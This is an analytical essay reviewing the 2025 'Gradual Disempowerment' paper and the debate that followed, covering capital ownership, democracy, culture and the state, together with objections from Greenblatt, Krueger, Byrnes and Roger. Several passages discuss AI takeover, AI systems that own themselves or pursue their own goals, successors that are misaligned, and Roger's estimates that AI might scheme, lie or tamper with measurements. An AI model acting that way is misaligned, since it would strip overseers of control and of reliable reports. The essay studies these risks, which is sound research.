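| Nobody can invest in everything | Most growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily buy into | Small savers still miss much of the growth |
| Owners can't capture all the value | AI systems keep some of what they earn | The systems pass their earnings on to their owners |
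| Growth dilutes old fortunes | AI systems reinvest and soon own most of the economy | The owners of successful systems gain instead |
| Managers know more than owners | AI managers make the real decisions | Managers report honestly, but owners may not follow |

His fourth reason relies on a simple calculation. If owners lose 1 percent of the economy to AI systems in each round of growth, after n rounds they have

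0.99ⁿ

of it, which is half after 69 rounds. Millidge thought that established owners usually capture less than half of the value in a fast-changing economy. If they kept exactly half in each round, they would have less than 1 percent after seven. The decline is slower if owners lose only a share of new wealth. If the economy doubles each round and AI systems take 1 percent of the increase, people keep half of the total for about 138 rounds. They would also be getting richer all the time, and Millidge himself expected people to live much better than they do now.

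Most of these losses occur only if AI systems keep wealth for themselves. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, arguing that people would probably keep most of the capital if they had aligned AI that could compete with unaligned AI. This is the strategy-stealing argument again, and Millidge's remedy is consistent with it. He wanted people to prevent self-sustaining AI populations from emerging and to use only agents that strictly follow human instructions.

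Other readers disputed the history. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, while another pointed to the French royal family and others who lost everything. Neither had figures tracking a whole class of landowners through industrialization. The comparison is also weak evidence about obedient machines, because the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats had ambitions of their own.

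Laine and Millidge disagree less than they seem to, because Laine was mostly describing AI that its buyers control, while Millidge was describing AI that can own property. If AI is intent-aligned, Millidge's first two reasons still apply, but the effects they describe would mostly move wealth from some people to others. Trammell and Patel provide some evidence that this has started. In the United States, the share of corporate capital in private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Ownership could therefore protect people who hold the right assets but do little for those with a house and a small pension.

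Even those owners need somebody to enforce their claims. A shareholder whose work nobody needs can't defend her shares by striking, and she has no military robots of her own. If the government orders its obedient AI systems to seize the company, her aligned AI adviser can only help her sue.

### Could democracy make up for the loss?

Trammell and Patel thought redistribution should become easier in one way, as long as democracy lasted. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses, but this would no longer be necessary. Their main proposal was a steep global tax on capital. It would have to be global because automated factories, which don't need to be near skilled workers, can move to wherever taxes are lowest.

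*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) considered two countries that start with equal amounts of capital. One raises its taxes, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as its rival after about eight years. At a 100 percent return, it would take only seven months. That country might eventually grow powerful enough to ignore sanctions from everyone else. The paper also classified the main proposals for sharing the gains, but set aside how states would raise the money.

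Trammell and Patel also considered whether voters could keep control once the state no longer needed their work. They wrote that people can have power because production requires them or because they can cause destruction. AI might let many more people make dangerous weapons, such as engineered viruses. They hoped society could find a way to keep enough of this "real power" widely distributed without devastating the world. They compared this to people going to the gym once their jobs no longer kept them fit.

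A co-author of the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" replied that viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to keep its population small or closely watched. He also argued that, besides their economic role, people influence the state by staffing its offices and police, by voting, and by being able to revolt. He expected AI to weaken all of these at about the same time. His objection to relying on violence is convincing, and Trammell and Patel didn't describe a safer source of power in any detail.

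Drago and Laine argue in their essay on remedies that better institutions won't be stable on their own, and that people should also stay economically useful by developing technology that makes human work more valuable. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to preserve labor's importance permanently, because the higher wages rise, the more profitable it becomes to build a machine that replaces the workers. In terms of the model, Drago and Laine want to keep t × ΔY from disappearing, while Trammell and Patel would rely on v. The first approach could gain time for the second, since people whose labor still gives them leverage can use it to demand laws and institutions that will protect them later.

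### What the labor share shows so far

As machines replace workers, labor's share of an economy's income should fall and capital's share should rise. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent. It has risen recently, to as much as 44 percent in American businesses outside farming, but it is lower and has changed less in the American economy as a whole.

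This doesn't show how much AI has reduced the labor share. Profits can rise because companies face less competition or move work abroad. AI can also raise profits before it replaces anyone, for example when chip makers sell expensive equipment to data centers. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare firms or industries that adopted it with similar ones that didn't.

The labor share is also an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. Workers who receive half of a country's income can shut down nearly its whole economy by striking, if nobody can replace them. Their pay might hold up until machines could run the power stations and railways without them, and strikes could then stop being an effective threat within a few years.

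## January 2025: the gradual disempowerment paper

In a January 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors made an argument like Laine's, but about the economy and culture as well as the state. They added that losing influence over any one of these would make it harder to keep influence over the others. Kulveit had already written about principals with conflicting wishes, and his co-author David Krueger had written *ARCHES* with Critch. Raymond Douglas was joint lead author with Kulveit, and the other authors were Nora Ammann, Deger Turan and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

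In the paper's terms, an economy, state or culture is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep these systems aligned explicitly when they vote or choose one product over another. They also do so implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought to run. For example, a government that wants a strong army has to keep its soldiers fed and reasonably loyal, whatever its constitution requires. Nobody designed this implicit alignment, and Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

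### The argument step by step

The paper lists six claims. The reconstruction below has seven steps, because the paper argues at length that AI will replace people (step 3) but leaves this out of its list.

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, though not all of it.
2. They do this partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they need human work and thought.
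3. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, and firms, officials and individuals will have strong reasons to use it.
4. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
5. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
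6. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
7. If this goes far enough, people will permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

How much influence people would keep after AI replaces them depends heavily on how much of society's current alignment with human interests comes from needing people, and the wording on this varies. In the executive summary, Kulveit and colleagues write that alignment has been stable "only because" thriving societies needed human participation. In the section on states, they attribute the majority of it to human involvement. Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), attributes "most" of it to people's usefulness. If "only" is right, replacing people removes everything that keeps society aligned with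 them, but if the share is 60 percent, people who can still vote, own property and appeal to a ruler's conscience might keep a good deal of influence.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee to show how an economy can serve people without anyone intending it to. A woman can buy the coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it mainly because somebody needs her work too. They add that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and that labor's share of the economy has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

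People also steer the economy deliberately, for example by going on strike, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they consider harmful. AI weakens all of these methods. An industry that people refuse to work for could use machines instead, and customers who have lost their wages have less money to withhold. Earlier inventions didn't have this effect because they took over narrow tasks. Someone using a calculator, for example, still had to decide what to calculate.

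Firms would have several reasons to replace people with AI. Firms that require human approval will decide more slowly than rivals that don't. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a new employee may need years of training. Employers must also pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage laws when they employ people, but face few similar costs for AI. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. If students expect AI to read X-rays in ten years, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the AI systems sooner.

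In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so wages may give little warning. Hanson's 2001 model had a similar pattern.

The paper describes a milder and a more extreme outcome for each system. In the economy, it calls the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People may be richer than today, from investments or government payments, but almost all economic activity eventually serves AI operations, such as building huge computing centers for purposes that have nothing to do with people. In the extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic necessities in an economy that looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

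The American figures show that people matter to the economy now, but they don't show that people's spending depends on their work. If machines did all the work and their human owners received all the income, labor's share would fall to zero. Consumer spending could still stay at 70 percent if the owners spent enough, though it would come from far fewer people. The figures are therefore better evidence that most people could lose their economic influence than that everybody could.

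### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, practices, values, art and media as culture, and treat it as something that evolves. Useful recipes and crafts spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ideologies spread too, but a community that adopts a very destructive one tends to fail in competition with others, and the ideology tends to die out with it. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, which has limited how much an idea can harm people and still survive.

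AI systems can also create, select and pass on ideas, and their output often ends up in the training data of later systems. The paper's example is Sydney, Microsoft's moody and sometimes hostile chatbot. Conversations that users posted and newspaper articles about Sydney entered the training data of other models. Llama 3.1 405B, which a different company built, can behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so the case doesn't show a pattern surviving without people.

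Much of the pressure to use AI in culture would come from its users. An AI companion can offer limitless patience and affection, which few people can get from their friends, and an AI tutor or therapist can serve far more people than a human one. Once enough conversation and entertainment pass through AI, anyone who avoids AI will miss out. At some point people may be unable to take part in certain areas of culture without AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

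The paper compares the milder outcome to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and digital media have helped many Indigenous artists produce elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human culture as a whole could end up in the same position. In the extreme outcome, AI systems make culture mainly for one another, and people can't understand it or are merely a resource in conflicts between ideologies.

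Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change, which could cause harm even if AI systems only tried to please people. Society took decades to learn to cope with spam and addictive social media. A political party could ask an AI system that is aligned with the party, but not with voters, to test a million slogans. The system might find ones that exploit voters' weaknesses before anyone had learned to resist them.

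Culture is the hardest of the three systems to judge, because it shapes what people want. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If AI companions gradually led people to prefer AI company to human company, everyone might report being satisfied. Culture would then be well aligned by the paper's definition, although people today might find the result horrifying.

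### The state

Kulveit and colleagues, like Laine, argue that even autocrats invest in their people because they need them. They add that states rely on most people obeying the law without being forced to. They write that the need for public education and the rule of law was a substantial factor in South Korea's and Taiwan's transitions to democracy two generations later. They also point to rentier states.

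AI could take over tax-paying work, policing and military service, which would weaken the leverage people get from their labor in the ways Laine described. The paper adds an argument about the legal system. Judges and officials now use discretion when they apply a rule, and citizens can usually find somebody who understands it. If AI systems write and interpret the laws, the rules may become so complex that people can't deal with them without AI.

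Governments would have reasons to allow this even if they didn't want to weaken their citizens. A country that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind its rivals, and AI can run public services faster and more cheaply. Rulers may also prefer AI to human officials because AI systems, "if successfully controlled", don't take bribes, build up their own power or object on principle.

In the milder outcome, crime and corruption fall, services improve and people still vote. But politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones, and the police can stop protests before they begin. The ministry described earlier is a small example. In the extreme outcome, the state works only for its own survival and removes people from decision-making because they cause delays or pose a security risk.

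The paper better explains why citizens would lose influence than why their rulers would. A president who replaces his generals with obedient machines gains power. Kulveit and colleagues expect even politicians to lose control over decisions, because they would rely on AI advice about systems too complex for them to check. That is dangerous if the advice is bad, but an honest AI adviser could tell the president how to keep control.

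### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three systems can work against people, even if they also let governments regulate companies and voters restrain governments. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Cultural movements have justified legal discrimination, and governments have seized property while controlling what people heard about it. If companies grow richer by replacing workers, they can spend some of the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

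*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that using one system to repair another can shift the burden onto the first. If people lose their wages, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but it then no longer depends on its citizens for taxes, while they depend on it for food. A government that protects people from manipulative AI media gains more control over what they see and hear. Giving voters more power could help restrain the government, but would also make it more vulnerable to AI systems that influence voters. In *Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit writes that people he talks to often move from one such solution to the next without considering that all the systems may be weakening for the same reason.

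Each system also has its own incentives to use AI. AI companies lobby against regulation, countries compete to develop the technology, and some people try to reduce the stigma of having a relationship with a chatbot. These actions can reduce human influence even if nobody intends them to.

Mutual reinforcement doesn't necessarily lead to a total loss, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lose 10 points of economic influence. Each point of economic influence lost costs them a = 0.5 points of political influence, and each point of political influence lost costs them another b = 0.8 points of economic influence. The total economic loss is

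10 / (1 − ab) = 10 / 0.6 ≈ 16.7

so the loop makes the loss two-thirds larger and then stops. If a and b were both 1.1, each round would be larger than the last and people would eventually lose everything. The paper gives good reasons to expect a loop but doesn't estimate its strength, which would determine whether people ended up somewhat weaker or powerless.

### History, predictions and definitions

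The seven steps rest on different kinds of support.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Society serves people fairly well | Description of the present, using the paper's definition of alignment | Evidence that people get much less of what they want than the paper assumes |
| 2. It does so partly because it needs them | Historical explanation | Many societies that treated people well without needing them, or badly while needing them |
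| 3. AI replaces people | Prediction | A long halt in AI progress, or lasting demand for human work |
| 4. People's influence then weakens | Prediction based on step 2 | Votes, property and law proving strong enough without labor leverage |
| 5. AI makes harmful incentives worse | History of the incentives, prediction about AI | AI improving law enforcement at least as much |
| 6. Losses spread | Historical examples, prediction about their overall effect | Systems correcting one another more than they harm one another |
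| 7. The loss is permanent and catastrophic | Prediction, partly settled by definition | People recovering their influence, or some people never losing it |

The argument depends mostly on the historical explanation in step 2. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have stripped people of their rights and committed genocide while still depending on human work. They answer that this dependence left people some influence, and that systems which fail to support basic human needs eventually collapse. But American plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers, and slavery there lasted for more than two centuries. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work without facing overwhelming force. A society may therefore have to depend on people's work in order to serve them, but that dependence clearly isn't sufficient. Even the claim that it is necessary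 goes beyond the evidence, because no large society has done without human labor.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, along with Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. Step 3 does assume this, since employers would still need people if progress stopped for long enough. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden leap in AI abilities, and a pause would only delay the later steps unless people used the time to protect their influence.

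Step 7 is partly true by definition. The paper counts a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people live comfortably forever. A reader who mainly cares about survival or living standards could accept every prediction in the paper and still not call the outcome an existential catastrophe.

### What the paper claims about aligned AI

In the executive summary, Kulveit and colleagues write that "methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient." The designer is usually the company that built the system, while the principal may be a pension fund manager who uses it. A system could do what its developer intended and still serve the manager badly. The claim could therefore be true even if aligning every system with its principal would be enough. The paper doesn't discuss the two cases separately.

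The remark about AI systems that follow their local goals while society drifts is not the only support for the claim. Kulveit and colleagues also say that the process requires no scheme or power grab by AI, only people and institutions following their own incentives. The clearest support is their passage about rulers who prefer AI officials, because they assume there that the rulers can control those officials. In that case, better alignment makes it easier for a government to do without its citizens.

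Other passages make more sense if alignment is imperfect. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI workers that act so fast and on such a large scale, but oversight matters much less if the workers are honest and try to do what their principals want. The paper also cites Christiano's 2019 post, which assumed that intent alignment had failed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and that AI media might exploit people for "goals useful to the AI systems", though an intent-aligned system would have no such goals of its own.

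Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that ordinary citizens could lose most of their influence even if every AI system obeyed its principal. The more extreme outcomes in the paper, in which nobody benefits from what the economy or the state is doing, mostly appear alongside AI systems or institutions that pursue ends of their own. The paper doesn't explain in detail how these outcomes could happen if the most powerful people had faithful AI.

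When Kulveit and colleagues later discussed the paper with readers online, Greenblatt questioned whether the scenario was plausible if single-single alignment took few resources. Duvenaud called this "an obvious objection that we didn't directly address in the paper". Another co-author acknowledged that the paper hadn't said much about AI takeover, although he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it made a takeover more likely.

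In *Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit expanded on part of the paper's argument. He thinks people who expect aligned AI to solve the problem imagine a superintelligent system that represents them personally. On the current path, he argues, a powerful company or government is more likely to have built the system and shaped what it is aligned to. By then, weaker AI systems will already have changed that institution and made it less dependent on people. The gradualness matters to him because people may lose their influence before anyone has an AI adviser good enough to protect it.

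*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, keeps the claim about alignment. Its lay summary repeats that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient". The new title, "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", states the conclusion more bluntly than the January title, which referred to systemic risks from incremental AI development. The conference version is 11 pages long, compared with 23 for the January version, including references and an appendix.

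The abstract also changed slightly. In January, it said that society's reliance on people kept society aligned with human "interests", which became "preferences" in July. The lay summary still uses "interests". "Preferences" fits the paper's definition better, but it makes the problem with culture harder to avoid, because AI can change what people prefer.

### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent, worldwide loss of human influence could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and raw materials to live well, and AI systems might outbid them for these resources. Markets might also stop supplying goods that only people need, once people have a tiny share of the world's money. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment remained cheap and plentiful.

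Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retired man's income is $100,000 a year and grows 3 percent annually, and that he spends $5,000 a year on food. If data centers and solar farms compete for farmland and the price of food doubles every two years, the same food will cost him $160,000 a year after ten years. His income will be about $134,000, so he will no longer be able to feed himself, even if almost everything else has become free.

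But rising land prices enrich whoever owns the land. If the owners are people, some of them become very rich and can keep enough land to grow their own food. This process could starve people who own little and still leave the landowners alive. For everyone to die, the land would have to pass to AI systems or institutions that no longer serve any human being, or industry would have to make the Earth uninhabitable before its owners stopped it. The paper gives no probability of its own for extinction, though it quotes Critch's 2024 forecast.

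### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labor and capital, as well as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content people still create and how deep people's relationships with AI become. Developers could also test whether AI systems can influence people's emotions or invent new ideologies. The political measures include the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and how much elections and other democratic methods still influence policy. The paper also recommends monitoring the use of AI in lobbying, where companies turn economic power into political power.

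Most of these would measure how much people use AI rather than how much influence they have lost. A minister whose AI system drafts every regulation may have more control than before if she can understand the drafts and reject them. Another minister may use AI for only a few tasks but be unable to stop using it. The paper lists the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question, and researchers have since begun working on ways to measure it.

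To limit the influence of AI, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidize their participation in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they will gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. The paper's argument also implies that taxing AI companies to support citizens would make those citizens more dependent on the state.

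Other proposals would strengthen people directly by making democratic procedures faster and more representative, making laws and institutions understandable, and developing better tools for forecasting and bargaining. In the longer run, Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human values. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this, or even a compelling picture of what success would look like.

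"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests AI delegates that would faithfully argue for people's interests and keep up with competing AIs. The delegates would have to be intent-aligned to be useful, so one of the paper's own remedies depends on single-single alignment. They would help only if ordinary people could get them and companies and governments had a reason to listen to them.

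## Early 2025: the first objections and the authors' answers

In a brief comment, Greenblatt objected that the paper's scenario was implausible if single-single alignment was easy, and pointed to what Kosoy and Christiano had told Critch in 2021. He admitted that he hadn't read the paper in detail, but later argued his objection more fully in exchanges with several of its authors.

### Greenblatt's argument

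People start out owning the capital. Greenblatt expected that each of them could have an AI representative, an aligned system that advises one person and invests and bargains on their behalf. Today a nurse with $20,000 in a pension fund can't afford a lawyer to read every company's proposals and tell the fund how she would vote. An AI system might do this for almost nothing. If representation becomes that cheap and good, then by the strategy-stealing argument of 2019, people who save should keep roughly the share of influence they began with.

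People without a representative could still ask an AI system for advice, as the leaders do in Shulman's 2021 argument about honest advisers. Suppose a company director is about to approve a new plan for running the firm. Unless the AI is plainly misaligned, it will tell her if the plan would leave her with no power, and she will then vote for a different one to keep her power. Greenblatt didn't think she would need an agreement with anyone else, writing that he expected "individual powerseeking to suffice for individuals not losing their power."

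He granted several exceptions. Small groups of people might use AI to seize power. Aligned representatives would protect people only if they could also survive weapons such as engineered viruses. He found it plausible that war would kill more than half of humanity during the transition, even without any misalignment. AI might drive people mad through persuasion, or people might use enormous new resources badly. Groups that were too scrupulous, or that refused to rely on AI, might lose out. He considered all of this very bad, but in each case he expected some people to remain in control. He thought only misaligned AI was very likely to disempower everyone.

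### The cost of an agreement

Duvenaud replied that there was a chance that aligning AI with its designers' intentions would be sufficient. He thought it was a good objection that an AI truly aligned with someone would help that person avoid multipolar traps. But he expected races to the bottom to remain hard to avoid, because people compete on so many levels. He thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. People might be fine if coordination is easy, but otherwise they might knowingly end up in a multipolar trap.

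In Alexander's example of a polluted lake, each fish farm earns $700 a month if everyone runs a filter and nothing if nobody does. An agreement to run the filters is worth having as long as lawyers and inspectors cost each farm less than that. AI representatives could do much of this work, which should make more agreements affordable. They would help less where a cheater can gain a decisive lead before anyone catches him, as in an arms race.

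Greenblatt answered that his argument didn't depend on coordination. Wasteful competition usually destroys some resources and moves others from one person to another. On the lake, the owners lose their profits, but humans still own the farms. He conceded that if everyone sought power separately, they could in principle do each other so much damage that some non-human entity ended up with nearly everything. But he didn't see a plausible case for this, and he didn't think the paper made one.

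Duvenaud did describe one possible route, in which a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want its written principles to favor world peace and others want them to favor the country's own interests, so its instructions are muddled. The AI never manages to arrange cooperation between countries, while factions at home compete to edit its principles. It ends up helping one particular power structure grow, and everyone else is permanently marginalized. He added that when change is slow, it is hard to tell a power grab from an effort to keep up with competitors, since founding a company or a political party could be either.

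The government in Duvenaud's story is a good example of how citizens could lose influence to an AI system that nobody has managed to give a clear purpose, but it is less clear that the winning faction loses influence too. If its members can still rewrite the principles, Greenblatt could accept the whole story and still call it a human power grab.

### Whom the AI serves

Kulveit disputed an earlier step in the argument because he expected the most capable AI to serve companies and governments, not individual people. He thought even chief executives and prime ministers often end up serving the institutions they nominally lead. A chief executive who stops trying to make her company grow, for example, may soon lose her job. If the company's AI serves the company, it will help her only as long as she does what the company needs, and after that it will help replace her.

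This is a strong point about the nurse, who didn't commission the fund's AI system and may never get one as good. It explains less well how everyone would lose power, because the chief executive is constrained largely by other people. Her directors can dismiss her, and the shareholders can dismiss the directors. Greenblatt expected all of them to vote to keep their own power. For Kulveit's argument to cover them too, the institution would have to stay on the same course even after everyone with a vote wanted it to change.

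Krueger believed that this already happens. He saw widespread corruption, coercion and failed coordination, and expected AI to make them worse. When Greenblatt asked how such problems could give power to anything non-human, Krueger answered that bureaucracies and automated decision systems gain power from them, and that people had to put up with stupid automated systems long before modern AI.

Krueger also thought that waiting for people to take advice would be ruinously slow. An AI system might soon simulate a human meeting in seconds, and a company whose directors spent hours or weeks reaching a thoughtful decision would be committing "organizational suicide". Leaders who turned down a faster system because it would disempower people would struggle to stay in office. Those who stayed would be the ones who cared about their immediate position, and they might feel powerful even as they handed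 over more and more decisions to AI.

Greenblatt replied that he had never expected people to approve each decision. He argued that if an AI system is really aligned with you and very capable, you do better by letting it decide everything than by asking it for advice. He wrote that handing over decisions is fine, and that "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits."

Greenblatt and Krueger were partly using different tests of power. By Greenblatt's test, the pension fund's clients keep their power as long as they can withdraw the money and spend it as they like. Krueger's test implies that they have already lost some of it, because nobody who answers to them decides how the companies treat people. The ministry is a harder case for Greenblatt's test because its power consists of the decisions it makes, and it has no profits to withdraw.

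### Two competing teams

Krueger proposed a simple model to show why he expected people to lose. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI systems, with people in charge at the start. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B tell theirs to do the same, but only in ways that ensure people stay in charge. Krueger predicted that A would survive but that its people would no longer be in charge.

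The result depends on what the people in B must do to stay in charge. B will be far slower than A if they must approve every major decision, but their AI can act as fast as A's if they only need to decide what happens to the winnings. Krueger's requirement that they be "sure" could still put B at a disadvantage. He expected checking that an AI system is aligned to remain very expensive, even when it is aligned, and he thought companies that released systems because they seemed aligned would beat those that checked.

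Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and suggested a different version with two AI companies, A and B. A wants power to go to AI systems descended from its own, while B wants its people to control as much as possible. No government intervenes. B is equally likely to finish at any point from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the company that finishes first takes everything. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power just as A's does, while using a tiny fraction of its resources to keep people alive and let them decide how to use the rest. B then wins almost half the time.

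If alignment isn't solved, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposed that a month of extra work would give B a 50 percent chance of success, either by solving alignment outright or by producing AI systems that try to keep people in power and improve their own alignment. B now has to start more than a month ahead, which happens in two of the six months' range, so its chance of winning with its people in control is

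2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

or a third of what it was. That is a serious loss, but Greenblatt blamed it on B's failure to align its AI in time and on A's indifference to keeping people in control. If the people in A did care, the two companies could try to reach an agreement.

He thought the main disagreement was about whether safety costs something once or forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that caution makes B grow 1 percent less than A in a single week and then costs nothing. B stays at 99 percent of A's size. If caution costs 1 percent every week, B falls to

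0.99^52 ≈ 0.59

of A's size after a year, and to about 7 percent after five years. Krueger expected such costs to persist. Greenblatt expected that after one costly effort, aligned AI systems would do most of the work of aligning the next ones.

Krueger had given an example of how the cost might return. An intent-aligned AI system could honestly tell its user that it can build a successor that has a 90 percent chance of being aligned and will let her beat her rivals if it is. She might say yes. If she accepted the same offer for seven generations, and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be

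0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

Nobody deceives her, and the first AI is trying to do what she wants. This is close to a case that would support the pessimistic thesis, where people get honest help and still lose control. But they lose control to a misaligned successor, so the example describes a takeover caused by competition. Greenblatt acknowledged that AI systems might fail to align their successors, and counted this as another one-time loss.

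### Keeping people alive

Another commenter doubted that keeping people alive would be so cheap, because the energy and land a person needs could support more valuable work by AI. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1 percent of world output, and expected that share to fall as the economy grew. The commenter replied that food is a low standard, and that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would cost close to all of today's output, although that too would become a smaller share of a growing economy.

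The commenter then compared two companies. One employs a person for $5,000 a month and spends another $5,000 on five AI workers. The other spends its $10,000 on ten AI workers. If each AI worker produces as much as the person, the first company pays about $1,667 per worker for the same output that costs the second $1,000, so investors will choose the second and the first will go bankrupt.

Greenblatt didn't dispute that people might soon be out of work. He claimed that some people would stay in control and could easily afford to keep the others alive. The commenter summed this up as a world where most people lose control and a few, perhaps only one to three, keep it. They asked whether such a world was desirable or even stable, since a country that spent heavily on its citizens might lose to one that spent everything on power. Greenblatt had said that the typical person shouldn't find his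 argument reassuring. He was objecting to the paper's stronger claim that nobody would keep control.

### Advice that people don't want

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, couldn't decide which side was right. On his optimistic days he agreed with Greenblatt, because people who hear that something bad is coming will ask how to prevent it, and the AI will tell them. But he also suspected a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that if people lack wisdom, an AI system that tries to satisfy their preferences won't create any.

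One of Byrnes's examples was Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, who could have consulted the best economists in the world. Byrnes thought they would all have warned him that price controls would harm the country, but Chávez didn't ask, didn't listen, or cared more about something else. Byrnes saw no reason to expect a different result if the advisers had been AI systems.

Another example was the decision by American officials to prohibit testing people for COVID-19 early in the pandemic. An honest AI would have told them this was a terrible idea if they had asked, but Byrnes thought nobody would have asked that. Junior officials would have asked what the standard procedure was, and senior officials would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An AI could have answered both questions truthfully without anyone reconsidering the ban.

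People can also avoid an adviser that tells them things they don't want to hear. Religious fundamentalists won't use an AI system that has a reputation for talking people out of their faith. Someone who badly wants to believe something may use AI to find better arguments for it. If a system states an unpopular truth, its developers may apologize and retrain it.

Byrnes used these examples to question Christiano's 2021 argument that an AI system must be misaligned if it lets its principal die when it could have prevented the death. Byrnes argued that people have conflicting preferences. A man may want to be alive in twenty years and also want to avoid questioning his beliefs or upsetting his colleagues now. An AI that respects the second wish may be following his preferences as well as anyone can, even if he ends up miserable or dead.

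Developers could make AI give more weight to the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes worried that the extra wisdom would then come from the developers, and that people who aren't yet wise would still choose which AI to build and use. He also worried that such a system would deliberately change its users, although the point of keeping AI correctable was to leave people in control. He could imagine answers to these concerns but wasn't sure he believed them.

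Byrnes's examples are good evidence that honest advice often goes unused, but weaker evidence that powerful people would ignore advice on how to keep their own power. Chávez's price controls hurt Venezuelans, but he remained president until he died. The officials who banned testing were protecting their careers. Greenblatt's director would be listening for warnings that he might lose power, which such people tend to heed, so the law of conservation of wisdom is a greater danger to the public than to its rulers.

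Kulveit told Byrnes that he had had similar thoughts before writing about principals with conflicting wishes, and that nobody had a good answer yet. But he was encouraged that existing AI systems already work out what people's values imply in new situations, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

In a different reply, a commenter drew on what Christiano had written about saving. The commenter argued that people who won't listen to AI advice will lose influence but those who listen will keep theirs, so humanity will suffer a one-time loss rather than lose everything. The commenter accepted that if only 1 percent of people listened properly, human control over the future could shrink a hundredfold. The listeners might also help others learn to listen. But if the listeners are mostly people who already run companies and governments, human control would survive only by being concentrated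 in that group.

### Roger's three conditions

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that society probably needs human work and thought to keep serving human interests. But he expected the process Kulveit and colleagues describe to give power to a few people, or to AI systems that were misaligned in a more ordinary way. He thought an argument about the risk of power concentration would be more robust, and hoped someone would write one.

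He named three conditions that hold today and that he expected to last. The first is that AI is aligned well enough for its makers to stop it from telling outrageous lies or tampering with measurements. The second is that no powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, above all the right to own property, before it is fairly confident that they share human values. The third is that there is no world war bad enough to destroy humanity or consume all its resources. Under these conditions, owners know what their AI systems are doing and can redirect them, and politicians can change a system that has obviously terrible results.

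The first condition worried him most. He put the chance that AI systems able to replace people would secretly scheme against them at perhaps 20 percent. Even without scheming, he saw perhaps a 10 percent chance that AI would lie and tamper on a large scale despite some effort to prevent it. If the 10 percent applies to the cases without scheming, the two combine to

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28 percent

He wasn't very confident in these figures. He thought that failing to meet this condition would be catastrophic in many scenarios besides gradual disempowerment, so people should work on it directly.

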